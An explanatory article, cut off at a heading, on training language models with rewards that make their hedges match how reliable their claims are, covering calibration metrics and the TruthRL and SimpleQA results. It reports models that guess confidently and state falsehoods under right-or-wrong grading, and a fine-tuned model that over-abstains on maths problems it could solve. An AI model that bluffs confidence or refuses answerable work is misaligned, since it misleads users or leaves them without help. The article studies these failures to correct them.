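# Training language models with factuality reward models to hedge claims in line with their reliability

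## Why language models have to be trained to hedge

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. They answer questions fluently, and in much the same tone whether they are right or wrong. Researchers have tried to change this by training models to hedge, which means telling the reader, in words or as a number, how likely a claim is to be true. One approach uses a factuality reward model, which is a second model or a checking pipeline that scores a text for the truth of its claims. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The hard part is designing a score that is highest when the model makes correct claims and hedges each one as much as its reliability warrants. A claim's reliability is the rate at which claims of that kind from that model are true.

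Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn. A model could state one of these claims flatly, as "Kalai was born on 15 June", or hedge it, as "I don't know his birthday; 15 June would be a guess, and almost certainly a wrong one".

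The date is false in both versions, but a reader of the flat version has no reason to look it up, because the model would state a date it had really learned in the same words. A reader of the hedged version will look it up or leave the field blank. The hedge also helps with the claims around it. If the model hedges only where it tends to be wrong, the reader can more or less trust its flat claims, whereas a model that hedged everything would be about as useful as one that hedged nothing. So the hedges have to track reliability. This property is called calibration, and it means that 70% of the claims a model makes with 70% confidence are true.

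### Where the false claims come from

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Some false claims come from false text, but a model would make errors even if the text were accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved a lower bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Even with error-free training text, a pretrained model whose probabilities fit that text will get such facts wrong at a rate of at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in it. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should invent birthdays at least roughly a fifth of the time. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many facts appear only once in the text, many others probably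 don't appear at all. The model has learned how sentences about birthdays are written but not the missing dates, so it can produce a hallucination, which is a plausible falsehood stated with confidence.

More knowledge reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions can't be answered, so no model will reach 100% accuracy. But a model can always abstain, for example by saying "I don't know", instead of making a false claim.

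After pretraining, supervised fine-tuning turns the text predictor into an assistant. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the network learns to predict those answers just as it earlier learned to predict web pages. McGill University's lecture slides *More on Large Language Models and RLHF* equate this with imitation learning, where a machine learns by copying an expert. Course slides from Linköping University put the number of demonstrations at 10,000 to 100,000 dialogues, compared with billions of words of pretraining text.

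In reinforcement learning the model stops copying. It writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and training shifts the model towards answers that earn more. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model: people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The usual objective is to maximise

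$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, and π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without a penalty like this, the policy's probability tends to concentrate on a few high-scoring texts, a failure that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls distribution collapse. Two algorithms are commonly used to update the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and moves the policy towards those that score above the group's average.

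### What demonstrations can teach

The obvious way to get a model to admit ignorance more often is to write demonstrations in which the assistant does so. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) recalled being puzzled for a while about why learning from demonstrations would not be enough in general.

John Schulman gave a reason in a talk the same year. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and, as Manke wrote for UC Berkeley, led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, a news site that reported the talk, he pictured the pretrained network as holding a kind of graph of facts. Fine-tuning teaches it a function that reads from the graph and puts the result into words. Suppose a demonstration asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". The network already holds that fact, so it learns to report what it holds. Now suppose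 a demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo", but the film was not in the network's pretraining data. Although the answer is correct, the network has no such fact to report, so it learns to produce a plausible title anyway.

Demonstrations can also train a network to withhold correct answers. This happens when the writer gives a wrong answer, or an "I don't know", to a question the network could have answered. A good demonstration therefore has to fit the knowledge of the particular network, which the people who write demonstrations mostly can't see. Having another model write them doesn't help. Schulman predicted that a small network fine-tuned on ChatGPT's output, as in the recipe behind the Alpaca model, would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more, because it would copy the confidence of a network with more knowledge.

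The same fault has a more general form, which does not depend on picturing the network as a store of facts. Let h stand for whatever the demonstrator knew and the model does not. A model that imitates perfectly learns the overall distribution of the demonstrator's text:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Drawing a text from this distribution amounts to picking a value of h at random, according to the probability the model assigns to each value, and then writing what a person who had seen that value would write. Suppose the demonstrator has a museum's opening hours on the screen and writes "It opens at ten". The imitator can't see the hours, and assigns a probability of 50% to ten o'clock, 30% to nine and 20% to eleven. So it writes "It opens at ten" half the time and one of the other hours otherwise, always in the tone of someone who has just checked. Its uncertainty is accurate, but it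 only shows in the spread across many answers, and the reader sees just one. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays look very much like answers produced this way.

The output doesn't show when the model is filling the gap, so the failure is silent. The problem also extends beyond facts. A model that imitates a demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic will seldom use a calculator, even if the model is bad at arithmetic. It will also ask clarifying questions about as often as the demonstrator did, even if it needs the answers much more. Putting everything the demonstrator knew into the prompt could solve this in principle, but people rely on too much unstated background for that to work in practice. A more capable model would still have the problem, because imitation does not reward calibration at any level of ability. If the model knows more than the demonstrator, it will copy the demonstrator's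 doubts even about things it knows.

Schulman's recipe still includes demonstrations in which the assistant expresses uncertainty, challenges a premise or admits a mistake. These teach the network how to word such responses, but they can't teach it when to give them.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to hedge, because it scores the model's own attempts. Suppose the reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model gets a question right nine times out of ten, answering without hedging scores 0.8 on average, so training reinforces it. If the model is right only once in ten, answering averages −0.8, so training favors "I don't know", which scores 0. The scorer needs only the correct answers, so nobody has to work out beforehand what the model knows. But the model does need some internal signal that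 distinguishes the two kinds of question, or what it learns will not carry over to new questions. Schulman thought that language models have such a signal, at least for simple questions.

The KL penalty treats a change in how firmly the model states its claims the same as any other change of the same size, including one that merely exploits a flaw in the reward. A penalty that was weak for changes that repair calibration and strong for all others would work better, but tuning β alone does not provide one.

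Schulman saw two difficulties with the reward. The first is that long answers tend to mix true and false claims, so a single grade of right or wrong describes them poorly. In the extreme case, an answer has one error in 100 lines of code, or misleads without containing an outright error. The second is that the reward model OpenAI was then using learned from rankings, so it predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful signal of how much better or more correct it was. Human raters add to the problem because they often lack the information to check a statement and rely on what sounds right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference and gives a plausible fabrication a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Training with such a reward model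 can push a language model's hedging in the wrong direction.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Training can teach a model to bluff even when the scorer marks every answer correctly and doesn't favor confident prose. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, then "I don't know" always earns 0, while a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues state this formally and prove it in a few lines by noting that at least one possible answer must have a positive probability of being right. Exams that take no marks off for wrong answers give students the same incentive to guess.

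Most prominent tests of language models are exams of this sort. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks in their preprint and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, an honest "I don't know" would probably still score lower, at 3 or 4 for failing to help the user, than a fair answer containing hallucinations, at 5 or 6.

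This evidence concerns public tests and bears only indirectly on training, since developers can train on any reward they like, including one that penalizes errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use test scores to choose data, algorithms and models throughout development, so a method that reduces false claims but somewhat lowers accuracy appears to make the model worse. When the training reward is itself just a mark of right or wrong, the calculation above applies directly to training.

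The remedy they propose is an old one from human exams, a penalty for errors, together with an instruction that tells the model what the penalty is. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from giving it. That is more than 0, the score for abstaining, when p(1−t) > (1−p)t. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. So it pays to answer exactly when confidence is above the threshold.

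With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2.) A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 if it answers, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Awarding 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, and setting t = 0 gives ordinary accuracy.

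The threshold also shows why Schulman's complaint about rankings matters. Nearly everyone would rank a right answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer, but rewards that fit this ranking can produce very different assistants. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for abstaining, the model should guess whenever it is more than 10% sure. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.9 means the model should abstain until it is 90% sure.

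A threshold has two limitations. Real users seldom tell a model how serious a mistake would be, as Kalai and colleagues concede. The threshold also determines only whether the model answers, and doesn't reward it for saying "probably" at 80% confidence and "perhaps" at 40%. Hedges are meant to convey such differences, so rewards that build on the threshold have to account for them.

### How often models answer wrongly, and how often they abstain

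In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four of the leading models at the time on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The wrong and no-answer shares below for the four larger models were calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
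|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |

SimpleQA questions tend to be obscure (one is about the years in which Santa Anna was vice president), so these figures don't measure error rates in everyday use. They do show how differently models behave when they are unsure. Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained, while Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions.

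The two small models illustrate this incentive. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5-mini, but made nearly four times as many false claims. When the instructions said that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously skipped, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. So its abstentions were fairly well placed, even though they lowered its accuracy.

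Telling a model the stakes helps, but not enough. The four larger models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four scored below zero, worse than a program that always printed "I don't know". A negative score at penalty 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, even though the models had been told that abstaining earned 75% credit.

A check from outside the model worked better. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. This works because the model's uncertainty shows up as variation between its answers, as expected from the argument about imitation. But it multiplies the number of calls to the model, and the output is still either an answer or a refusal, with no hedge. GPT-5 would also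 score seven points lower on an accuracy leaderboard, which counts only right answers.

Models abstain much more readily when they have no partial knowledge of the subject. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented species names, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. Across all models, 33.6% of responses still assigned the invented species to a knowledge group, with rates ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the invented names but answered 44% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, so a good record on invented names is weak evidence about questions on which a model has partial knowledge.

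Kalai and colleagues cite two documents on what developers aim for. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any confidence threshold for answering. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a "net score" that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, so guessing raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. That threshold applies to a test, and outsiders can't tell from it or from OpenAI's ranking how hedges were rewarded during training.

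## What it means for a hedge to match a claim's reliability

Nobody can check a hedge against a single claim. If a model gives a claim 70% and the claim turns out to be false, the 70% may still have been right, since three in ten such claims ought to be false. Checking takes many claims: gather all those to which the model gave 70%, look up how many are true, and compare. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value c of stated confidence,

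$$\Pr(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c$$

Suppose three models make the same 100 claims, 60 of which are true, but hedge them differently. Model A gives every claim a 60% chance of being true. Model B gives 50 of the claims a 90% chance, and 45 of those are true. It gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and 15 of those are true. Model C gives every claim a 100% chance, which amounts to not hedging.

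### Calibration error, the Brier score and resolution

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of claims that are true on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the two values are equal. Model A has one point on the diagonal, at 60%, and Model B has two, one at 90% and one at 30%. Model C is overconfident. It states 100% confidence but 60% of its claims are true, so its only point lies well below the diagonal. An underconfident model's points would lie above the diagonal.

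Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

In practice, few claims share exactly the same stated confidence, so evaluators group claims with similar confidence into bins. For each bin b, n_b is the number of claims, c_b is the claims' average stated confidence, and a_b is the share of them that are true. N is the total number of claims across all bins. Models A and B both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, and Model C has an ECE of 0.40.

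ECE depends on the width of the bins. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses bins a tenth wide. Suppose a model swapped Model B's two confidence levels, giving 30% to the claims that are mostly true and 90% to those that are mostly false. Its ECE would be 0.60 with bins a tenth wide but 0 with a single bin, because its average confidence is 60% and 60% of its claims are true. Narrow bins avoid this problem but hold few claims each, so chance alone moves the points off the diagonal. These deviations don't cancel, because ECE adds up distances regardless of direction. If Model B made 100 new claims with the same reliability, its ECE would typically be about 0.04.

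The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Model A's 60 true claims cost 0.4² = 0.16 each and its 40 false ones 0.6² = 0.36 each, which averages to 0.24. Model B scores 0.15 and Model C 0.40. So the Brier score separates A from B where ECE does not, and a little algebra shows why. In a group of claims that all have stated confidence c, and of which a share a is true, the average squared error is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The term (c − a)² disappears if the model is calibrated. The rest, a(1 − a), remains however well the model chooses c, and is small only if nearly all the claims in the group are true or nearly all are false. Averaging over the groups g, and writing ā for the share of all claims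 that are true, gives

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(c_g - a_g)^2 \;-\; \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(a_g - \bar a)^2 \;+\; \bar a(1-\bar a)$$

The sum with the minus sign is the resolution, which measures how far the model's hedges sort claims into groups that differ in reliability. The last term is 0.24 for all three models because they make the same claims.

| Model | ECE | Squared calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
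|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B: 90% or 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| C: 100% on everything | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 |

ECE alone therefore can't distinguish a model whose hedges show which claims are shaky from one whose hedges reflect only its overall accuracy. The difference matters a good deal to a reader deciding which claims to act on. Suppose the reader gains 1 point by acting on a true claim and loses 3 by acting on a false one, and so should act only on claims that are more than 75% likely to be true. A reader of Model A acts on nothing and scores 0. A reader of Model B acts on the 50 claims marked 90% and scores 45 − 5 × 3 = 30. A reader who trusts Model C's stated confidence acts on all 100 claims and scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60.

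Whether a hedge matches a claim's reliability also depends on how the claims are grouped. Suppose B's 50 good claims are about capital cities and the others are about birthdays. Model A's 60% is right for the 100 claims together, but 30 points too low for the capitals and 30 points too high for the birthdays. ECE doesn't detect these errors because it groups claims by stated confidence, which is the same for all of Model A's claims.

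Many studies of language models use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well stated confidence separates true claims from false ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for Models A and C, no better than chance, and 0.81 for Model B. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, so if Model B wrote 52% and 51% in place of 90% and 30%, its AUROC would stay at 0.81 while its ECE rose to about 0.30.

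### Accuracy and abstention

Models A and C are equally accurate, but their ECEs are 0 and 0.40. A model can be calibrated and nearly always wrong if it gives 5% confidence to answers that are right 5% of the time, while a model that is right 95% of the time is badly calibrated if it gives every answer 60% confidence. Hedging can show readers how likely an answer is to be wrong, but it doesn't correct the answer. In the SimpleQA test, 28% of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro gave were wrong. If it had attached 72% confidence to every answer it gave, it would have been calibrated on that test, but the same 28% would still have been wrong.

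Good abstention doesn't guarantee calibration either. Suppose Model B declined to make the 50 claims it rates at 30% and stated the other 50 flatly. It would abstain in the right places, but its remaining claims would have an ECE of 0.10, because a flat claim implies 100% confidence and only 90% of these are true. The reader would also lose 15 true claims along with the 35 false ones. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) object to abstention on this ground in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, which defines calibration through the forecasts a reader makes from a text. Their example is a doctor who has to choose a treatment after reading a case report written by a model. Unlike "I don't know", a report that gives 60% to one condition and names two others as possible helps the doctor choose.

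Abstention also makes calibration figures harder to compare, because claims a model never makes don't count toward its ECE. A model can therefore lower its ECE by omitting the claims it would hedge poorly.

### Faithfulness

A hedge can also match the model's own uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty is accurate. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score this property, faithfulness, for an answer that contains n claims:

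$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\mathrm{dec}_i - \mathrm{conf}_i|$$

The decisiveness dec is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on the answer's wording. The internal confidence conf is the share of new answers that don't contradict the claim when the model is asked the same question another 20 times. DeepSeek-V3 gave three contradictory birthdays for Adam Kalai, so by this method it had very little confidence in any of them, and stating one without a hedge would be unfaithful.

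Suppose a model's training text repeats the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains so often that the model gives the myth every time. All 20 new answers agree, so conf is 1 and stating the myth flatly is perfectly faithful. If the model repeats 100 claims this consistently and states them all flatly, but 40 are myths or other errors, it is Model C, with a faithfulness of 1 and an ECE of 0.40. Training could teach the same model to put 60% confidence on each of these claims, since 60% of them are true. It would then be calibrated, but its faithfulness would fall to 0.6 if it still gave the same answers every time.

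Yona and colleagues give two reasons for preferring faithfulness in such cases. Hedging the myth misrepresents the model's state, and calibration requires the model to distinguish its true claims from its false ones, which it does worst where hedges matter most. A model that can't distinguish them can be calibrated only by hedging everything equally, as Model A does. But the problem there is poor resolution, which faithfulness doesn't fix. Such a model's faithful hedges may well differ from claim to claim, but the differences would be unrelated to whether the claims are true. The misrepresentation argument depends on what a hedge is for. Someone deciding whether to look up a date needs to know how likely the date is to be right, and the model's internal state matters only as evidence of that. Faithfulness does have a practical advantage, since it can be measured without an answer key. A factuality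 reward model scores truth, so training with one aims at calibration.

Readers may not know what a hedge means, even when it is a number. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) point out in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that "an 80% chance" could mean either that the model is 80% sure or that the answer is 80% likely to be correct.

Without special training, models seem to do badly on faithfulness too. Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models of the time on two sets of factual questions. They averaged faithfulness evenly over the levels of internal confidence, so a model that never hedges scores 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Asking for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, but the link between hedging and internal confidence stayed weak.

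Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best basic prompt for each dataset. They also checked whether models were more faithful on datasets where their internal confidence was better calibrated. They describe the correlations as mostly below 0.25 in size, but only half of those they report are, and several versions of the Tulu 3 model were clearly more faithful where calibration was worse. Either way, calibration doesn't reliably predict faithfulness. Two methods meant to improve calibration also lowered the faithfulness score. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.57 to 0.21 with one method and to 0.13 with the other. The second method is a way of estimating uncertainty, so the 0.13 may reflect the estimate as much as the hedges.

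### What readers make of "probably"

Model B's hedges are numbers, which are easy to score. But most hedges are words, and computing an ECE for them requires someone to assign a probability to each.

Psychologists have been asking people what probabilities they attach to words like "likely" since at least the 1960s. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average answers for 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants included students, physicians and science writers. Most of the averages varied only modestly between studies, but "possible" had distinctly different meanings for different people. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz) found that phrases built on "probable" and on "likely" were interchangeable, and that "likely" lies closer to 50% than "unlikely" does.

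The average probability people assign to a hedge hides a lot of disagreement between individuals. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In a workshop described in *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, participants had to put a number on the "fair chance" of success that the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave President Kennedy for a CIA plan to topple Castro. Their answers ran from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. *Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, also reports that people interpret phrases such as "very likely" differently.

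In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) proposed describing a term like "likely" with a function over probabilities from 0 to 1 instead of a single number. The function is 0 for probabilities the term clearly excludes, 1 for those it clearly covers, and in between for borderline ones. Context matters too, because people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common and, with frequency held constant, when its consequences are more severe. "A possible side effect" may therefore convey different probabilities for a headache and a stroke.

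The ECE of a model that hedges in words depends on how readers interpret those words. Suppose Model B writes "very likely" where it used to write 90%, and "possible" where it used to write 30%. If readers take "very likely" as 85% and "possible" as 42%, its ECE is 0.085. For a reader who takes "possible" as 17%, the ECE is 0.09, and for one who takes it as 89%, it is 0.32, although Model B's text is the same in each case. The last reader also ranks the two groups of claims in the wrong order, since 89% is higher than the 85% for "very likely". Model B's resolution stays at 0.09 throughout, because the two phrases still distinguish the two groups.

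Evaluators increasingly use another language model to interpret hedges. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and gave similar values, though these tended to be somewhat higher. The gap was largest for "possible", at about 51% against 37% in the human averages they used. Those averages come from Mosteller and Youtz's collection, which predates chatbots, so they can't show how people read a chatbot's hedges today. Petridis and colleagues also cite work by Belem and colleagues, who found that a model assigns a higher probability to the same phrase when it treats the hedged statement as true, and that this effect is much stronger in models than in people. If a model used as a judge does this, its scores partly depend on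 whether it treats the claim as true.

The instructions to the judge also matter. Liu and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of how decisive a hedged answer sounds. On short answers, their chosen setup had a correlation of 0.67 with those ratings, compared with 0.21 for the setup of Yona and colleagues.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer science questions using hedges, then fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers best predicted which answers were correct. "Very likely" came out at 0.36, against 0.85 in a table they compiled from human studies, and "almost certain" at 0.68 against 0.92. They interpret this as a difference in what the words mean to GPT-4o and to people, but the fitted numbers depend on how often the answers were right, so they are closer to estimates of reliability. When Petridis and colleagues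 directly asked models, including GPT-4o, what such phrases mean, the models' readings of "very likely" were close to the human ones. The simpler explanation is that GPT-4o uses the phrase in roughly the ordinary sense and is overconfident when it does. Some of the fitted values probably rest on few answers, since plain "likely" came out at exactly 0.

Fitting can also make a model's hedges score as better calibrated than they are for its readers. Duan and colleagues used a further statistical correction to reduce the expected calibration error of GPT-4o's hedges to an average of 0.03 on three sets of questions. The correction changed the probabilities assigned to the phrases but not the answers, so a reader without the fitted table would still take "very likely" to mean about 85%.

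Training a model to hedge in words requires translating probabilities into phrases. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this using the average probability that people assign to each of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) also try to capture how much readers disagree. They represent a hedge as a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the average reading, and α + β grows as readers agree more. To hedge an answer, their system looks for phrases whose curves resemble a target curve. This would favor a phrase that nearly everyone takes as 60% over one that averages 60% because half the readers take it as 30% and half as 90%. However, the readers used for their phrase list are language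 models, so their disagreement may not resemble that among people.

### Hedging by being less precise

A person who isn't sure that someone was born in 1944 can say "probably in 1944" or "in the 1940s". The second claim has no hedging word, but it is vaguer than "in 1944" and so more likely to be true. Jiang and colleagues treat this vagueness as a form of hedging. On their account, a claim commits the speaker to a set of possibilities. "In 1944" commits the speaker to one year and "in the 1940s" to ten, while abstention, the extreme case, leaves every possibility open.

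Conformal linguistic calibration sets how vague a claim should be. For each question in SimpleQA, the method samples 100 answers from a small Llama model and groups those with the same meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds the others in order of similarity to it. For instance, if the most common answer to when Brexit happened is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016 even if 2016 came up more often, because "2019 or 2020" is easier to express as one vaguer claim. GPT-4o then writes a claim to cover each of the growing sets. A threshold λ sets the share of the 100 samples that the claim has to cover, so a higher λ means a vaguer claim.

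To choose λ they split the questions in half. On one half they knew which claims were correct, and used a statistical test to find values of λ for which the error rate R stays within a tolerance ε with high probability:

$$\Pr(R(\lambda) \le \epsilon) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here α is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. On the other half of the questions, accuracy rose as the claims grew vaguer, and it stayed within the guaranteed range. Simply asking the small model to be less specific worked much worse. The model tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" regardless of how uncertain it was.

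Jiang and colleagues report that their method lifts a small model above GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA, but the two scores aren't comparable. They changed the grading so that an answer no longer loses marks for being less specific than the correct one, while GPT-4o's 38.2% comes from the ordinary test. ECE and the Brier score also don't penalize vague claims. They allow a fair comparison of Models A, B and C because all three make the same 100 claims, but a model that chooses its own claims can improve its scores by making less informative ones.

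The loss of information is clearest in the output of a rewriting model trained on these examples. At the lowest confidence requirement, the model left the claim "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" unchanged. At the next level, it wrote that he was born in 1994, which is still useful. One level higher, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which gives the reader almost no information.

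Even a sensible vague claim such as "in the 1940s" leaves out that 1944 was the model's best guess, so a reader who wants to search an archive doesn't know where to start. The reader also can't tell how sure the model is of the decade, because the guarantee concerns the error rate over many questions and isn't stated in the sentence. But nobody has to work out what "probably" means, and the claim can go straight into a summary or a database. A model can also give both a safe claim and a best guess, as in "in the 1940s, probably 1944".

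## Rewards that make honest confidence the best policy

In the simplest case, the model answers a single question that has one known correct answer. A program or a second model compares the model's answer with the correct one, and the reward depends on whether they match. Even in this case, a reward that looks sensible can teach the model to give wrong answers on purpose.

### Paying for abstention

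In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward that gave −1 to everything except a right answer, including "I don't know". They trained the models on questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents.

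They trained with GRPO, scoring a right answer 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times, with two right answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25. The abstentions score above this average, so training makes them more common. If the model had been right four times and wrong twice, the average would have been +0.25 and training would have made abstentions less common. Training therefore favors abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%.

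These are the results for Llama with retrieved documents, averaged over the four test sets. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention. Without retrieved documents, it also raised the error rate from 53.1% to 63.3%. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by about eight points but cut wrong answers by more than half. The model trained with it also abstained fairly selectively, doing so on 84.5% of a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly.

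The model's gains also carried over to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its right answers rose slightly. For comparison, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on demonstrations. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and relabelled the questions the model never got right with "I don't know". This model did far worse on GSM8K, abstaining on 91.3% of the problems, although the untrained model solved 83% of them.

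Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 make answering worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. On CRAG, as this threshold rose, abstentions increased from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. They conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but they measure balance as right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same reward that model was trained on. If an abstention counts for half a point, the model trained with 0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained with 0 scores 49.2.

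So each threshold needs its own training run, unless a model can adjust to a threshold stated in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train such a model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold at random, stated it in the prompt, and applied the matching penalty for errors. But the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold was, and too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. They had more success when the model stated a probability with each answer, which lets readers apply their own threshold.

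### Scoring a stated probability

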